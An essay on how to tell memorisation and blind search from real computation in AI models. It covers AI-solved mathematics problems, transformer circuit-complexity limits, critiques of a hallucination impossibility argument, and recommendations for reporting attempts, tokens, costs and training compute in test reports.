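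Trying every possible text is as impossible as building a complete lookup table. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the counterexample. So the models must have narrowed the search well, though it is still unclear how well, or how many attempts they needed.

Published cost estimates suggest some of the searches were modest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding its ten August results took about $2,000 worth of tokens. Leech and colleagues put the October results very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each, too little for thousands of agents to have worked on each problem. But OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results, and it released prompts and summaries of the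 model's attempts for only ten of them.

In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that evidence of this kind had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists his reasons. Companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost, and outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Alpöge worked with Claude on both of his results, for instance, so some of the ideas may have been his. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a solution combining known techniques can be legitimate research, but that it can be hard to judge how much of it is new.

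Adamczewski and Bloom's own test deals with most of these difficulties. They chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other systems solved none. That rate is low, but a lookup table would not be expected to solve any.

The third round of First Proof, a test that mathematicians ran in October, used ten research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them for $36 in total, with no human input. ProofCouncil, which runs the same model many times, solved nine for $1,888, over 50 times as much. The extra search helped, but the model solved most of the problems with little of it.

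Mathematicians also make many failed attempts, so search alone isn't a sign of poor understanding. But two systems that produce the same proof could differ greatly in how well they understood the problem if one needed three attempts and the other needed three million.

### Whose understanding the medallists mean

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

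The declaration is about people, not about whether the models understand their proofs. It describes how a new proof normally passes through talks, discussions and simplifications until it reaches a textbook that students can follow. The medallists fear that a flood of solved problems will break this "human transmission chain", a concern that would apply even if a model understood its proof perfectly.

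Their point is still relevant to testing models. A solved problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight because people had no other way to solve hard problems. If a machine can find the answer in another way, a solution no longer guarantees insight, just as a good definition no longer guarantees that the one who gives it can use the concept.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human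 understanding central, but allows that someone might be happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI models as well, which assumes the models could do it.

First Proof offers some evidence on this, because its reviewers graded explanations as well as correctness and found the writing generally weak. Even ProofCouncil, which solved nine of the ten problems, received negative average scores on a third of its answers. But people can understand a proof and still explain it badly, so a tester would learn more by asking the model what happens to its argument when one of the theorem's assumptions changes.

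## Measuring the computation behind an answer

Publishing the number of attempts would help readers distinguish a targeted search from a blind one. A test could also record time, memory, stored data and the work done before the question was asked. No single measure is enough, as a multiplication problem shows.

### Three ways to multiply

Suppose we test three machines by having them multiply two 20-digit numbers. The first machine has a table of every product. Each number has 10^20 possible values, counting those that begin with zeros, so the table has 10^40 entries, but the machine can answer as soon as it has read the 40 digits. The second machine adds one number to itself repeatedly and uses the other to decide when to stop. Its program is tiny, but it needs up to 10^20 additions, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion a second. The third machine uses the school method, multiplying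 each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adding up the results. This takes 20 × 20 = 400 digit multiplications, plus the additions.

| Method | Program and stored data | Work per answer | Working memory | Work done beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 10^40 products | Reading 40 digits and one lookup | A position in the table | 10^40 multiplications |
| Repeated addition | A few lines | Up to 10^20 additions | About 60 digits | None |
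| School method | About a page | 400 digit multiplications, plus additions | A few dozen digits | 100 products of single digits |

All three machines give the same answers. A tester who rewards only speed will prefer the table, and one who rewards only short programs will prefer repeated addition. Even Levin's measure, which combines program length and running time, probably ranks repeated addition above the school method, because the time spent on all those additions adds only about 70 bits to its score.

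A limit of one second and one gigabyte would exclude both the table and repeated addition. The tester would still have to ask about memory and precomputation, since a short program could fill a table before the test began.

A low step count is also ambiguous, because a machine can take fewer steps than the school method either by storing more or by using a better method. A machine that stores the 10,000 products of two-digit numbers needs only 100 lookups. One that applies Karatsuba and Ofman's method twice needs about 225 digit multiplications and no larger a table than the school method. The tester needs to know how much each machine stores to tell these cases apart.

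### How much one pass can do

A language model's design limits how many steps it can take before it answers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token of the prompt through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using the previous layer's results. A longer prompt therefore requires more arithmetic but no more sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that if the numbers inside a transformer have a length in bits that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, a threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce whatever the transformer does in one pass. Each gate in a threshold circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. Constant depth means that a longer input may require more gates but never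 a longer chain of them. The title refers to a possible tradeoff between speed and depth. Doing so many operations at once makes training on a huge scale practical, but it keeps each pass shallow.

Suppose someone hides five different balls under five cups, reads out a list of swaps and asks where each ball ends up. The obvious method takes one step per swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) mentions a widely held conjecture that no constant-depth threshold circuit can solve this kind of problem for lists of every length. But a model that writes down the new arrangement after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

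In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps before its answer when the input has n tokens.

| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only what constant-depth threshold circuits can do |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups |
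| About n squared | Decide whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Any polynomial in n | Solve exactly the problems in P |

The proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, at a rate of one written token per step. The tape doesn't fit inside the network, so the tokens serve as a record of what the machine has done. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how the transformer reads the tape:

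1. It adds up the machine's past moves to find its current position.
2. It finds the last time the machine was at that position.
3. It reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

This shows that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealized transformer, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical.

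If a question requires more successive steps than a model took, a correct answer must come from a stored result, a shortcut or luck. For example, a tester could ask the model to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by N, and repeat this a million times. Starting from 2 with N = 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, then 4 again, so anyone who notices the cycle can work out that the millionth is 9. If N is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a way to skip ahead without the primes. A model that gave the right answer immediately must have seen it before, found the primes or another shortcut, or guessed.

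Few questions support the inference so well, because it depends on how many steps have to follow one another rather than on the total number. A solver can combine a thousand swaps of cups in pairs, then combine the results in the same way, and finish in ten rounds, so a model with enough layers might calculate the answer in a single pass. Multiplication is even less suitable. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 400 single-digit multiplications, but these don't depend on one another, and constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply numbers of any length, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding the product in a single pass.

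The text a model writes is also an unreliable record of its steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked as well as readable reasoning. Identical dots can't carry a result from one pass to the next, but they give the network more positions to compute in at once. In another experiment, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text without hurting its performance on a formal task. The number of tokens still limits how much computing a model could have done.

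### Limits that rest on conjectures

Nobody has proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can't solve every problem in P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out. If they can, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't put any polynomial-time problem beyond a single pass. Their examples of problems that one pass can't solve, such as solving systems of linear equations, therefore depend on a conjecture. The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs and concern exact solutions, though they often extend to approximate ones where theorists have shown that approximation is also hard.

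Most theorists expect the conjecture to hold, but they also trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis before it was refuted. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed within a month. Szeider observes that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now has a false premise. The proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't help much here because it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, according to Computational Complexity.

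Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to test such conjectures. If a network trained on a supposedly sequential problem also solved much harder cases perfectly in one pass, that would be a hint that the problem isn't sequential. So a tester who sees an impossibly quick answer can't immediately attribute it to memorization, since the conjecture might be wrong.

### Sikka and Sikka's threshold

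Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a bolder argument in *Hallucination Stations* by counting all of a model's operations, not just successive ones. They estimate that a model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The small Llama model they measured performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is a request to explain renewable energy or to find a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve.

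They conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". Like Block, they judge an answer by the process behind it, so they count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the task.

They are right that a fixed amount of work can't complete a task that requires more. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that for any such time limit, some problems require more time. But the proof doesn't show that their examples are among those problems, and several are not.

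- **Counting strings.** They say that a model can't work out how many strings of k tokens a set of n tokens allows, because listing them takes about n^k steps. But the number is simply n^k, which takes a few multiplications to calculate.
- **Multiplying matrices.** They give the cost for two n-by-n tables of numbers as n³. A prompt that contains both tables has at least 2n² tokens, so by their own formula the model performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, which is more than enough. The n³ figure is also the cost of one method. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) explains that OpenAI found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps and then proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic can grow more slowly.
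- **Checking a route.** They say that confirming the shortest route through 20 cities means comparing about 10^17 routes. A method from 1962 builds up the best route through each subset of the cities instead, and gives an exact answer in about 4 × 10^8 steps.

Sikka and Sikka believe the limit still applies to models trained to reason before answering, though they call this an intuition. One reason is that each pass still has the same complexity. But such a model makes another pass for every token it writes, and Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that enough passes can solve any problem in P. Their other reason is that models write far fewer tokens than many tasks require. This is a serious objection to asking a model to write out an exponentially long solution, but whether a model fails depends on its token budget and the method it uses.

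They also concede that several language models working together can do more than a single model can, and that composite systems may help. An agent that writes a program and runs it on another computer is such a system, so the theorem goes too far in including agents. A tester should still record that the computation happened elsewhere, because an agent with a calculator may know when to multiply without being able to multiply by itself.

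A theorem may guarantee that a model fails on some input without showing that such inputs are common. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), which predates Sikka and Sikka's paper, makes this point about other impossibility theorems, but it applies to theirs too. Failures at arithmetic are also a poor guide to what later models can't do. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to multiply large numbers, and admits he didn't imagine that AI would be finding his proofs within five years.

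### Counting the attempts

Repeated attempts add computation that a single transcript doesn't show. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of its attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

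If the model had a 15.9% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would have solved 82% of them. Even 250 attempts solved only 56%, so the model had a fair chance on some problems and almost none on others. More attempts would presumably have solved a few of the rest.

Brown and colleagues note that better coverage translates directly into better performance only where a computer can check the answers, as with code and formal proofs. Elsewhere, someone has to choose among the attempts, and the chooser may supply much of the skill. Coverage also means little when guessing is easy. Ten random guesses at each four-option question would give 94% coverage. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and say how the final answer was chosen.

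### Accuracy at a price

Agents multiply these costs, because they call a model many times and use other software between calls. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argues that tests must control for cost, or researchers will build extremely expensive agents just to top a leaderboard. It recommends plotting accuracy against cost. Suppose one agent scores 60% for $1 a task, another 70% for $5 and a third 65% for $8. The first two are reasonable choices, but the third is not, because it costs more than the second and scores lower.

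Kapoor and colleagues prefer measuring cost in dollars to using substitutes such as the number of parameters when choosing a system to use. That is sound advice for a buyer, but someone who wants to know how a system reached its answers also needs the number of parameters, because it limits how much the system can have stored.

Later work has made the measurements more detailed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes tests of agents that attack and defend computer systems. Each test had a spending limit that the agent didn't know about. A run that succeeded after spending $3 counts as a success for any budget of $3 or more and as a failure for any smaller budget, so one set of runs gives a success rate for every budget below the actual limit. These rates may be too low for small budgets, since an agent that knew it had only $2 might have planned differently.

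*AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the cost per success as well as the cost per task. An agent that charges $0.50 a task and succeeds 25% of the time costs $2 per success, while one that charges $1 and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25. The survey also recommends reporting tokens, tool calls, retries, hardware and the delay that only the slowest 5% of tasks exceed.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tests also evaluate the harness, and that testers should read the transcripts. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, and the score alone would not have shown that it solved the customer's problem.

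Costs also change quickly, so any cost in a test report needs a date. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold and 25-fold in the cost of solving problems from two mathematics benchmarks. It also cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the price per token for a given level of performance may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. A test that costs $100 today would cost about $30 a year later at the slowest of these rates and 10 cents at the fastest.

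In research tasks, a tester could also count the experiments a system needs. *TastyBench*, a project to measure how well language models choose experiments, calls good research judgement a multiplier of computing efficiency, since a researcher who picks the right experiment doesn't have to run the others. If one system reaches a result after 10 experiments and another needs 200 with the same task and tools, the first was probably searching less blindly. But the count would leave out the computing used to train each system and to choose its experiments.

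### Prices, training and secrecy

A company can halve its prices without changing the computation its model performs. Prices also fall when chips improve, and discounts for repeated prompts can make the second run of a test cheaper than the first. *Beyond Success Rate* deals with part of this problem by averaging prices over three providers. But costs also fall because the same performance soon becomes possible on much smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the leading models.

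Operations are a better measure of computation than dollars. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one that uses 10 billion parameters and writes 50,000 tokens does as much arithmetic as one that uses 500 billion and writes 1,000. The first makes 50 times as many passes, which matters for problems that need successive steps, while the second can store 50 times as much. A report should therefore include both tokens and operations.

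Training computation is also hard to assign to a single answer, because it contributes to every answer the model gives. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. A 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10^13. If the model gives a trillion such answers, each one's share of the training adds less than 5% to that figure. If it gives only a million, training accounts for nearly all the computation behind each answer.

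Dividing precomputation by the number of uses is a fair way to spread it across answers, but it doesn't help to identify memorization. Filling the table of 10^40 products took one multiplication per entry. If people then asked every question exactly once, the table would have required no more multiplication per answer than the school method. This measure would make the table look like a calculator, so a report should give the total precomputation separately.

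Developers often withhold the sizes of their models and details of their training, so outsiders can't calculate operations or limits on storage. This is a good reason not to require those figures for every test, but testers should still report the rest. They can count attempts, tool calls and elapsed time themselves. Developers usually bill for hidden reasoning, so the number of tokens is available even when the text isn't. Anyone can measure the size of an open model, and the developer of a closed one could disclose its size to an independent auditor, who could publish a range.

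### What a test report could contain

Most of the useful entries are already within a tester's reach.

| Entry | What it helps to detect | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new questions at several token budgets | Stored answers, and reliance on written steps | Tester |
| Number of attempts and method of choosing among them | Blind search, or skill supplied by the chooser | Tester |
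| All tokens generated, including hidden ones | Reasoning left out of the transcript | Tester, from the bill |
| Harness, tools and transcripts | Computation done elsewhere | Tester |
| Price, provider, date and elapsed time | Results too costly or slow to use | Tester |
| Number of parameters, or a range | Room for large stored tables | Developer or auditor |
| Total training computation and the date the training data ends | Precomputation and contamination | Developer or auditor |

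For the multiplication problem, a tester could draw 1,000 random pairs of 20-digit numbers and allow one attempt at each, without a calculator. Even if each of 15 trillion training tokens had been a different solved product, the chance that a given pair was among them would be about 1 in 10^27, so stored answers couldn't explain a good score. The tester could then repeat the test with no written steps, with up to 500 tokens of them, and with up to 5,000. If accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% as the token limit increased, this would be good evidence that the model was using the written steps to calculate. If accuracy was already near 100% without written steps, the model would probably have a parallel method for multiplying, and researchers would have to look inside the network to find it.
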